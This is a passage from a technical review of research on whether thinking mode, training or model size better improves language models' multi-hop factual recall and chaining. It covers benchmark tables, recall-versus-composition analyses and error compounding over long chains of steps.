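Training had a larger effect than turning on thinking mode. Kim and colleagues trained the 4B model by reinforcement learning on single-hop questions and HotpotQA, without search and with thinking mode off. With thinking still off, its score rose from 23.3% to 29.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 4.3% to 6.0% on MuSiQue, neither of which was in the training data. The trained model beat the untrained 8B model on both and tied with it on HotpotQA, so training helped about as much as doubling the parameters. Practice at giving short factual answers may explain part of this gain, as it seems to in *KG-o1*.

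### When the model can look things up

Thinking has less consistent effects when a model receives documents. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 on facts that arrive in successive chunks of text and change over time. Switching on thinking improved results by 15.4% on questions that require connecting several facts, compared with 8.0% on questions that only require counting. This fits the view that thinking helps most when a model must combine facts, but the test also required tracking changes, which ordinary multi-hop questions don't.

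In tests by Kim and colleagues, the benefit of thinking depended on how the model searched. After a single search, thinking added 4 points to the 4B model's average score and nothing to the 8B model's. When the 4B model could alternate reasoning with searches, thinking added 2 to 4 points on the three large multi-hop sets and 19 points on Bamboogle.

Thinking slightly lowered the average scores of models trained with reinforcement learning to search, from 46.9% to 46.0% at 4 billion parameters and from 49.4% to 47.8% at 8 billion. Models trained with thinking on searched less often and spent more tokens reasoning. When the reasoning limit was doubled, they used the extra tokens but did no better. When a model can search, long reasoning can therefore replace a search that would have found the missing fact.

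### Size and thinking on one scale

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the effects of both size and thinking on the compositionality gap, which makes their results unusually easy to compare with the claim. For this part of their study they used four tasks with 100 examples each:

- from a park to its country to the capital (Mount Rainier, United States, Washington, D.C.)
- from a book to its author to the author's year of birth
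- from an English word to its opposite to the Spanish translation
- from a number to that number plus 100 to double the result

Only the park and book tasks require chaining facts about the world. These are the average gaps over the four tasks:

| What changes | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Llama 3, 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| Size | OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
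| Thinking, same size | DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| Thinking, unknown sizes | GPT-4o to o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Within both families, each increase in size narrowed the gap by less than the one before, and going from 70 to 405 billion parameters in Llama 3 didn't narrow it at all. This is better evidence of diminishing returns than anything in *KG-o1*, because the sizes are known and there are more than two of them. But the 405-billion-parameter model had been instruction-tuned, and the 70-billion-parameter one apparently hadn't. That could partly explain why the gap stopped narrowing, since instruction tuning can change how a model responds to a bare list of examples.

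V3 and R1 have the same parameter count, and the 10-point drop from V3 to R1 is probably real. With at most 400 examples, the 95% margin is at least 6 or 7 points, and it grows with each example excluded because a model missed one of the single steps. The larger drop from GPT-4o to o4-mini is weak evidence about the effect of thinking at a fixed size, since both models' sizes are unknown, and Khandelwal and Pavlick say the cause is hard to identify.

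The non-thinking models had to answer immediately. Each prompt contained ten input-answer examples followed by a new input, and the model had to complete the pattern. The reasoning models could first use up to 2,000 tokens of thinking. The experiment therefore compares models that think first with models that write no steps, rather than with models that use a standard chain of thought.

This matters a lot for a model such as GPT-4o, which rarely answered the SOCRATES questions correctly without written steps but usually did with them. Those questions are different, but a short chain of thought might well have made GPT-4o's gap as small as o4-mini's.

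The V3 and R1 results support reading (a), which compares thinking with answering at once. They also give some support to reading (b), since thinking improved DeepSeek's models by 10 points while going from 70 to 405 billion parameters did not improve Llama 3. But this compares different model families. Over its whole range, Llama 3's gap fell by about 13 points per tenfold increase in size, slightly more than the drop from V3 to R1.

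The plateau followed by a drop also seems to fit reading (c), but it can't establish that long thinking was necessary. It also doesn't show that the reasoning models succeeded on the same questions where the larger Llama failed.

### DeepSeek-V3 against R1 with written steps

The Chinese benchmark includes the same two DeepSeek models and places V3 in the group that uses short chains of thought. R1's advantage nearly disappears:

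| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop questions | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.3 |
| Sub-questions, 3 hops | 82.3 | 85.9 | 3.6 |
| Full questions, 3 hops | 72.8 | 75.9 | 3.1 |
| Sub-questions, 6 hops | 83.9 | 86.9 | 3.0 |
| Full questions, 6 hops | 64.2 | 66.9 | 2.7 |

R1 scored about 3 points higher on the full questions, which could be chance, and its lead on the sub-questions was at least as large. If R1 were much better at chaining, its lead should be larger on the full questions than on the sub-questions. This weakly supports reading (a) and suggests that R1 is slightly better at answering individual questions rather than at combining the answers. The comparison can't test readings (b) or (c), because both models are the same size.

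Qwen3 showed a larger gain on the full questions in the same benchmark. V3 may write more useful steps without a thinking mode than Qwen3 does with thinking turned off, but the published scores can't confirm this. Since the gains differ, a gain measured in one model family shouldn't be assumed to hold in another.

### One teacher, with and without thinking

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025, first titled *When Does Reasoning Matter?*) is the best-controlled test of training a model to think. The study gave one teacher, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same prompts with thinking on and off. Some copies of a Qwen2.5 base model then learned from the teacher's thinking traces and answers, while others learned from its answers with thinking off. The two students in each pair therefore had the same size, starting weights, prompts and teacher.

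The team did this at five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with 1.3 million general examples or 300,000 mathematical ones. Three language models judged the answers without giving credit for the reasoning. The non-thinking students, which served as the baseline, could write short steps before answering, as the teacher may have done with thinking off.

With the general examples, thinking helped in 18 of 20 combinations of size and task type. The exceptions were the two smallest models on general multiple-choice questions. These are the scores for three of the sizes, without and then with thinking:

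| Task type | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 37.0 → 60.5 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 66.1 → 74.2 |
| General, multiple-choice | 65.2 → 65.0 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 82.3 → 90.4 |
| Maths, open-ended | 24.1 → 43.7 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 53.6 → 74.7 |
| Maths, multiple-choice | 41.2 → 56.1 | 60.3 → 70.9 | 76.2 → 90.9 |

The same scores show how large a non-thinking student must be to catch up. The next table gives the smallest one that did at least as well as each thinking student:

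| Task type | 1.5 billion, thinking | 3 billion, thinking | 7 billion, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 14 billion | 14 billion | none |
| General, multiple-choice | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | none |
| Maths, open-ended | 7 billion | none | none |
| Maths, multiple-choice | 3 billion | 14 billion | none |

"None" means that even the 14-billion-parameter student fell short. On open-ended maths, learning to think therefore helped more than a fourfold increase in size. On general multiple-choice questions, it didn't help at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 3 billion it helped less than a 2.3-fold increase in size. These comparisons are between students of equal size, and the ranking often reverses when the students use equal amounts of computation.

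The catch-up sizes also depend on how good the baseline is. On general open-ended tasks, the non-thinking students trained on maths did better at every size than those trained on general examples (66.5% against 56.4% at 7 billion parameters). The 7-billion-parameter thinking student trained on general examples scored 70.4%, which is 14 points above the non-thinking student also trained on general examples but only 4 above the one trained on maths. Similarly, when all the students trained on maths, a 7-billion-parameter model without thinking was enough to beat a 3-billion-parameter one with thinking at open-ended maths (59.6% against 57.5%).

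The subject of the training data also matters. After training on maths alone, the thinking students did worse than the non-thinking ones on general open-ended tasks at every size, by 23.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 1.6 points at 14 billion. This gives reason to doubt that reasoning learned from maths will carry over to multi-hop questions, at least in small models.

Boizard and colleagues obtained similar results with a different teacher and Gemma 3 students, so their findings don't depend on one model family. The findings clearly support reading (a) for most of their tasks, and reading (b) for a factor of two on many of them. But the general open-ended tasks involve answering questions about a supplied passage and following instructions, and none of the main benchmarks tests chaining facts from memory. Since the students never had to recall a bridge entity, the study can't test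 reading (c) for multi-hop questions. Adding a closed-book multi-hop dataset to this design would be one of the most useful experiments on the claim, especially as the team has released its training data and several of the students.

### Long traces for factual questions

One study did train models of several sizes to think about factual multi-hop questions. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, collected traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on about 3,500 questions from a dataset called ComplexWebQuestions. One question in the dataset asks who was president in 2012 of the country whose currency is the Unidad de Valor Constante (Rafael Correa of Ecuador). They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the traces and compared them with the original models, both with and without the instruction "Think step-by-step".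 These are the percentages correct on about 3,500 test questions from the same dataset, according to a language-model judge:

| Parameters | Original, plain question | Original, step by step | Fine-tuned on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.2 | 13.9 | 23.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.5 | 26.3 | 33.8 |
| 3 billion | 38.2 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| 7 billion | 46.5 | 43.8 | 43.5 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 49.8 | 48.5 |
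| 32 billion | 49.1 | 49.7 | 48.5 |

The baseline included a standard chain of thought, which made the smaller models worse. Fine-tuning on traces clearly helped models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but from 7 billion upwards it made no difference or slightly lowered the score. On Mintaka, another dataset in the study, its lead over a standard chain of thought shrank from 9.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters to nothing at 14 billion. This supports reading (a) only for small models. Boizard and colleagues found the opposite pattern for general multiple-choice questions, where the smallest models gained least.

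The quality of the traces may explain why the larger models didn't improve. The judge accepted the final answers of only 49% of the traces, but the training set included them all. A model that gets 19% of the questions right can learn something from such examples, but the 14-billion-parameter model was already right about as often as its teachers. However, the teachers also produced a second set of traces after receiving relevant facts from a knowledge graph, and 65% of those were correct. The larger models still didn't improve when trained on this set, scoring 48.1% at 14 billion parameters and 49.1% at 32 billion.

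The result also depends on the scoring method. Under a loose form of exact match, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.7 points higher after training on the original traces than with a standard chain of thought, but 1.3 points lower when scored by the judge. The judge's scores are more believable here, because the loose match rated the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model above Qwen2.5-72B.

The results contradict reading (b). Up to 14 billion parameters, the next larger model without traces always beat the fine-tuned one, even though it was only two or three times the size. The results don't support reading (c) either, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the single facts.

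Size also stopped helping on this dataset. The original models improved from 19.2% to 50.0% between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 72-billion-parameter model reached only 51.4%. This matches the plateau in the claim, but thinking did not produce the gain that is supposed to follow. Faulty questions may be part of the reason. One asks which main religion of Eastern Europe has worshippers who also attend a cathedral in Batticaloa, Sri Lanka. There was still some room for improvement, since OpenAI's o3-mini scored 55.8% and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.2%. Both are reasoning models, but o3-mini's size is unknown and the distilled model comes from the Llama family, so their lead over Qwen2.5-72B can't be attributed to thinking alone.

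## Whether thinking improves chaining or recall

A model that does better on multi-hop questions with thinking on may be combining facts better, or it may just be recalling more of them. Single-hop questions help separate the two because they require only one fact. If thinking raises accuracy on "Who is Christian Bale's wife?", it must be doing something other than combining facts. Several studies from 2026 found gains on such questions, some above 10 points, so better recall probably accounts for part of many multi-hop gains.

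### How better recall raises multi-hop scores

Suppose a model recalls any one fact with probability p, independently of the others, and combines the facts correctly with probability c once it has recalled them all. Its accuracy on questions with k hops is then:

accuracy = c × pᵏ

If thinking raises p from 0.70 to 0.80 and leaves c at 0.60, accuracy rises from 29% to 38% on two-hop questions and from 14% to 25% on four-hop questions, even though chaining hasn't improved. A larger gain on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones therefore doesn't by itself show that thinking helps with chaining.

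On six-hop questions in the Chinese benchmark from the previous section, thinking raised Qwen3-14B's score on the sub-questions from 60.5% to 67.7%, a factor of 1.12. By the formula, that alone would multiply its score on the full questions by 1.12⁶, or about 1.96. The actual factor was 1.84 (from 21.9% to 40.4%). The formula exaggerates the effect of recall here because the hops are clearly not independent, since 60.5% to the sixth power is only 5% and the model scored 21.9% without thinking. Still, a modest improvement in recall could explain much of what looks like a large gain in chaining. On three-hop questions, better recall explains little of the gain, since the formula predicts a factor of 1.03 and the actual one was 1.13.

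### Facts a model stores but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested separately whether models store a fact and whether they can produce it when asked. Their dataset, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

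To test encoding, they gave the model the original text, stopping just before the name "Bobby Paterson", and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. The model counts as encoding the fact if it passes either test with thinking off. To test knowledge, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two about who the bassist was and two about which band Paterson helped to form. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. Passing means getting more than half of eight attempts right, excluding answers that the grader could not mark as right or wrong.

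Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it, even with thinking.
- Recall failure: it encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts or guessing well.

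The team tested 13 models and graded about 4.5 million answers. The Gemini and GPT-5 models have had training in thinking, while GPT-4.1 and the Gemma 3 models used a standard chain of thought instead. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent of all facts except in the last column:

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Direct recall, share of encoded facts |
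|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode nearly all the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 26% and 34% of them. (The paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%.) Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly, and at most about 20% of the facts it did not encode.

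In most of the models trained to think, thinking raised both the chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right and the chance of getting nearly all of them right. More varied guessing can't explain this, because it would raise only the first. In the Gemma models, a chain of thought raised only the chance of getting at least one attempt right and made the answers less consistent, so the benefit may depend on training and not just on writing more.

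The recovery figures somewhat overstate the net benefit of thinking. A model can recall some facts only when thinking is off, but the profiles still count these as direct recall.

The last column of the table, calculated from Calderon and colleagues' figures, shows that the share of encoded facts Gemma 3 recalls directly rises from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 47% at 27 billion. This suggests that recall improves with size, whereas Calderon and colleagues conclude that size increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve its recall. Recall failures become more common as a share of all facts mainly because the larger models have more encoded facts to fail on. The compositionality gap has the same problem with denominators.

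### Rare and reversed facts

Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages studied and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones, which reduced the recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

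Reversing a question also makes recall harder. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions correctly without thinking, but only 74% of reversed ones. Thinking added 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones, narrowing the gap to 2 points. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so they evidently store the link in a form they can recognise in either direction.

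Both results matter for multi-hop questions, which often involve obscure bridge entities and may ask for a fact in the opposite direction from how the training text states it. A question about which band Bobby Paterson formed needs only one fact, but a multi-hop question might use that band as its bridge entity. If thinking helps the model recall the band's name, the model may answer the multi-hop question correctly without being any better at chaining.

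### Extra tokens as room to compute

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for the cause of these gains. They sampled 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. They then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. The advantage from thinking persisted as k grew, and often widened. It should have disappeared if thinking only made likely answers more likely. For Qwen3-32B on the corrected subset of SimpleQA, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

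Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to be the main reason thinking helps. Of the 1,000 questions in that subset, 903 are labelled single-hop. Thinking helped no more on questions labelled as multi-step or requiring reasoning than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions to rule out a moderate difference.

Part of the gain comes from generating extra tokens, regardless of their content. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than with thinking off even when its trace only repeated "Let me think." The model might work better just because it is in thinking mode, but writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it many times. This suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for computation, much as filler helped other models chain facts without written steps.

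On SimpleQA, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length matched real thinking across the whole range of k. For a single answer, filler came close to real thinking, scoring 26.2% against 27.9% on SimpleQA and 55.4% against 56.9% on EntityQuestions (the figures for real thinking come from slightly smaller sets of questions). Filler gave more than three-quarters of the benefit of real thinking in this setting. The trace's content seems to matter more for answers that the model reaches only after many attempts.

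### Related facts as reminders

The content of the trace also helps, apparently because related facts make the right answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. They tested it in four steps:

1. A language model extracted the facts stated in each thinking trace.
2. It removed those that only repeated the question.
3. It removed those that gave away the correct answer or the answer the model had chosen.
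4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with thinking off and the remaining facts in the prompt.

The facts helped much more than filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens. A listed fact could still mention the answer in another context, and so might hint at it. When the team removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the list helped less, but still more than the filler.

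One of their example questions is who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without thinking, the model answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt listed the first nine kings. The team presents this as priming, but going through a list to find the tenth item looks at least partly like reasoning, so recall and reasoning can be hard to separate even on single-hop questions.

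### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can also remind itself of things that aren't true. The team used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question, and compared traces where every fact was correct with traces containing at least one false one:

| Correct final answers | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (corrected subset) | 41.4% | 26.4% |
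| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so these differences exaggerate the effect of false facts. When the team compared traces for the same question, those with a false fact still did worse, but by much less. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the error, since a model that recalls one thing badly in a run may recall everything badly in that run.

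Choosing only reasoning traces with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This isn't much use in practice, because a system that can search the web to check the facts could search for the answer instead. But the gains suggest that developers might improve recall by rewarding correct facts during training.

A false statement in the reasoning is likely to do more damage on a multi-hop question than on a single-hop one, where the model can still recall the right answer. If the model names the wrong actor in the first step of the Batman question, it will then try to recall the wrong person's wife.

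### Training models to recall

Developers mostly teach reasoning on mathematics and code, so models may not have learned the best way to search their own memory. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt tested this by training GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning. These are the percentages correct when another model first extracts a single answer from the response and the scorer then checks whether it contains a reference answer:

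| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 45.2 | 24.6 | – | – |
| Thinking on | 60.1 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| Thinking on, after training | 70.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 | 4.1 |

Before any new training, thinking added 15 points on TriviaQA and 6 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The training added another 10 points on TriviaQA and 4 on Natural Questions. It also added 2.1 points on HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset. Under exact match, the HotpotQA gain was 9.5 points, so most of that larger gain came from better-formatted answers.

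The improvement came without much longer or visibly better reasoning. The average trace on HotpotQA grew from 161 to 188 tokens, and the trained model often named the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling".

Reinforcement learning can in fact improve recall with no written reasoning at all. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct direct answers to single-hop questions, and removed any test question about a fact that appeared in training. These are the percentages correct on Natural Questions:

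| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4 | 25.2 | 27.9 | 34.6 |
| After training | 34.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 | 49.6 |

After training on recall, the 7-billion-parameter model almost matched the untrained 72-billion-parameter one on this dataset. The training therefore helped about as much as a tenfold increase in size, without thinking and presumably without adding new facts. Given 256 attempts per question, the untrained models usually found the same answers, so the training mostly made stored facts easier to retrieve. Some of the gain could come from learning what kind of answer such datasets require. But models trained on one dataset also improved on others, except SimpleQA, where they had rarely stored the answer to begin with.

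A reasoning model may recall more than an ordinary model of the same size because of its reinforcement learning, whether or not it uses its thinking tokens well. This complicates comparisons between the two. Comparing the same weights with thinking on and off avoids this problem.

### How far a better prompt can go

An ordinary model can also catch up if the prompt tells it how to search its memory. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight pairs of ordinary and reasoning models. One of their prompts asks only for the answer. Another asks the model to recall related people and things first or, for a medical code, the categories above it. These are the results for one pair, in per cent:

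| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts), answer only | 43.0 | 51.3 | 8.3 |
| PopQA, recall related facts first | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0.0 |
| Medical codes, answer only | 54.1 | 77.8 | 23.7 |
| Medical codes, recall categories first | 71.7 | 79.2 | 7.5 |

V3 evidently had many of the facts that it failed to give when answering directly. But the prompt did not close the gap for every pair. Kimi K2's thinking version still led by 8.6 points on PopQA.

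Training a model to imitate a reasoning model's traces may not bring the same benefit. On the medical codes, with a standard chain-of-thought prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 38.0%, compared with 47.5% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version and 51.3% for a reasoning version. The team read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers and found that in about 80% of them, it wrote words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess. The thinking model in *KG-o1*'s fairest comparison is also distilled, so that comparison may understate how much other kinds of thinking help with recall.

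### How strong is the evidence for stored facts?

The claim that recall is the bottleneck depends heavily on WikiProfile's encoding test, in which the model typically sees about 100 words before the missing name. A capable model might infer the name from this text without having stored the fact, and the test would then count a good guess as encoding.

The passages don't simply give the answers away, since the team tried to remove guessable facts and the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% with the same passages. But a larger model could be better at using the clues in them. Running the test on facts from after a model's training, or on invented facts like those in *SynthWorlds*, would check this directly. If a model completed many of those passages correctly, the encoding figures would be too high.

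*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) offers some independent support with a much smaller clue. Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters received only the first token of the correct answer. This fixed about 60% of the failures that thinking could also fix, but only 27% to 34% of the others. We would expect this difference if the clue and thinking both help models recall stored facts, but also if some questions are just easier to guess. The test for thinking was also lenient, since one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough.

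The rules for encoding and knowing also differ in a way that makes recall look worse. A model is counted as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four others. If it had an independent 95% chance of passing each of the six, it would be counted as encoding 99.8% of the facts but knowing only 81%, even though the tests were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller. Still, GPT-5 directly recalled 65% of its encoded facts when it had to answer in both directions, and 83% when it had to answer only the direct questions. For ordinary direct questions, the rate of recall failure is therefore about half the headline rate.

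Faulty questions probably have a smaller effect. The team checked 50 facts on which three of four leading models had given wrong answers and found errors in only three of those facts. The choice of grader also seems to matter little, since graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of a sample of answers.

The choice of facts limits the result more seriously. The team looked for facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could test small models too. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia as a training source. The figure of 95% to 98% is therefore weak evidence about facts from local newspapers, specialist journals or company records. On harder questions, stored knowledge still seems to grow roughly with the logarithm of model size. A model can't recall a fact by thinking if its weights don't contain it, and the only remedies for such facts may be more parameters,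 better training data or search.

### Why size can't stand for knowledge

These results undermine the assumption in *KG-o1* that parameter count represents knowledge and thinking represents reasoning. With the same weights, GPT-5 recalled 62% of the WikiProfile facts without thinking and 84% in at least one of the two modes, with or without thinking. The assumption would attribute the whole 22-point difference to reasoning, although the questions have only one hop. It also misclassifies some effects of size, since larger Gemma models recalled a greater share of the facts they had stored.

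In the double-gate tests by Yu and colleagues, thinking also helped on questions where the model already knew every fact reliably, so better recall doesn't explain all of the benefit. They report that thinking reduced failures overall by a factor of three to five.

Even here, recall could play some part. A model may reliably give the date of the first powered flight when asked, but fail to retrieve it while comparing four events. Thinking lets the model recall each date separately and write it down, which helps with both recall and chaining.

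To find out how much better recall and better chaining each contribute, a researcher could ask every single-hop question with thinking on and off, then measure the multi-hop gain only where the model answered all the relevant single-hop questions correctly in both modes. Supplying the facts in the prompt would be a further check, because the model would no longer have to recall them. If thinking still helped as much, the gain would have to come from combining the facts or from reading the question more carefully.

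## What happens as the chain of facts gets longer

Each extra hop gives a model another chance to go wrong. With independent steps of accuracy p, its chance of completing k steps without an error is:

success = pᵏ

To find the length at which success falls to one half, set pᵏ to 0.5 and take logarithms:

k = ln 0.5 / ln p

For p = 0.95, this gives 0.693/0.0513, or 13.5, so the model is more likely than not to finish 13 steps but not 14.

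| Accuracy per step | Success over 4 steps | Success over 10 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 6.6 steps |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 13.5 steps |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 138 steps |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a plateau on short tests can therefore hide large gains on long tasks. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5%, for example, adds 69 steps to the length a model can manage. But this does little to make extra parameters useful on ordinary multi-hop questions, because most datasets stop at four hops, where the same improvement adds only 2 points.

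### When the formula fails

Models complete more long chains than the formula predicts because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every step right on half the questions and 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 13% of 40-step chains, but it completes 51%.

Errors can also increase much faster than the formula predicts. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, put chains of facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, and switched reasoning off. A Kimi model answered 99% of three-hop questions correctly, then 81%, 58% and 29% as the chains grew to four, five and six hops. If its error rate per step had stayed constant after three hops, it would have scored 98% at six. This looks more like a limit on how many steps the model can take without writing than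 like a steady risk of slipping. (The number of decoys was fixed, but each one grew with the question, so the prompt went from 34 facts at two hops to 102 at six.)

The formula also assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method that looks a few steps ahead and combines overlapping predictions so that the model can recover from errors. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), researchers repeated operations and compared the results, which made the arithmetic more reliable over the 196 dependent steps of MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint. If repeated attempts failed independently, a majority vote of three would raise accuracy per step from 95% to 99.3%, and the 50% length from 13.5 to about 95 steps. But voting helped only marginally when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma 3 12B, presumably because the attempts tended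 to make the same mistakes.

### Carrying out a long plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can keep going when it doesn't have to plan or recall anything. Their prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

In a test without written reasoning, all but the two smallest of the Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion) got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. A constant error rate would mean about 95% accuracy at every step, which is lower than its accuracy on the first, so the model must have become less reliable as it went on. The models could easily look up numbers or add pairs of numbers separately, but they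 made errors when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

Larger models handled much longer chains of facts, and the gains didn't appear to shrink with size, although each family had at most four sizes, which is too few to establish a law. This is evidence against the first half of the claim, because the prompt supplied all the facts, so extra storage can't explain the improvement. Size still helped when the Qwen3 models used thinking and the Gemma models used a standard chain of thought.

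In a second test, the models received many words at once and had to give the sum. The team looked for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words when it answered immediately, while R1, with the same number of parameters, handled over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. However, a standard chain of thought also made the lists considerably longer, so the gap between V3 and R1 doesn't measure how much long thinking adds beyond short written steps.

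These tasks are easier than multi-hop questions in one respect, because the next word to look up is always clear, even if the model's total is wrong. In a multi-hop question, each lookup depends on the previous answer.

### Errors that lead to more errors

To find out why accuracy fell over time, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models did better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When the history contained mistakes, even these models made more mistakes of their own, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Increasing model size largely solved the problem of longer prompts but did not solve self-conditioning.

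Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. A standard chain of thought didn't have this effect in Gemma 3. This is some of the best evidence for reading (c), that thinking fixes problems that adding parameters does not.

But the thinking traces didn't refer to the earlier answers, so thinking may have helped mainly by making the model ignore them. Deleting older turns from the prompt also helped a Gemma model that wasn't thinking. A multi-hop question requires the model to use its earlier steps, which are usually in the same trace, so it's unclear whether the benefit would carry over.

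*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a model's mistake can persist through later steps. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, had to number a series of records. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's numbers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct number before each message, it recovered within two steps every time.

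The model also had to spot repeated records, and its error rate rose from 0.19% per step to 1.1% after step 200. At the lower rate, it would have a 68% chance of completing 200 steps without an error, compared with 11% at the higher rate. Much of the increase came from the test's design, which made the later steps harder because only they included records last seen 150 or 300 steps before.

### More hops or more text to search

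In Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), *NOVELHOPQA*, the questions require one to four paragraphs from a long excerpt of a novel. The models wrote a chain of thought, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. These are the percentages correct with excerpts of 64,000 tokens, and in the last column with only the necessary paragraphs:

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 4 hops, necessary paragraphs only |
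|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92.51 | 87.66 | 84.99 | 82.15 | 94.80 |
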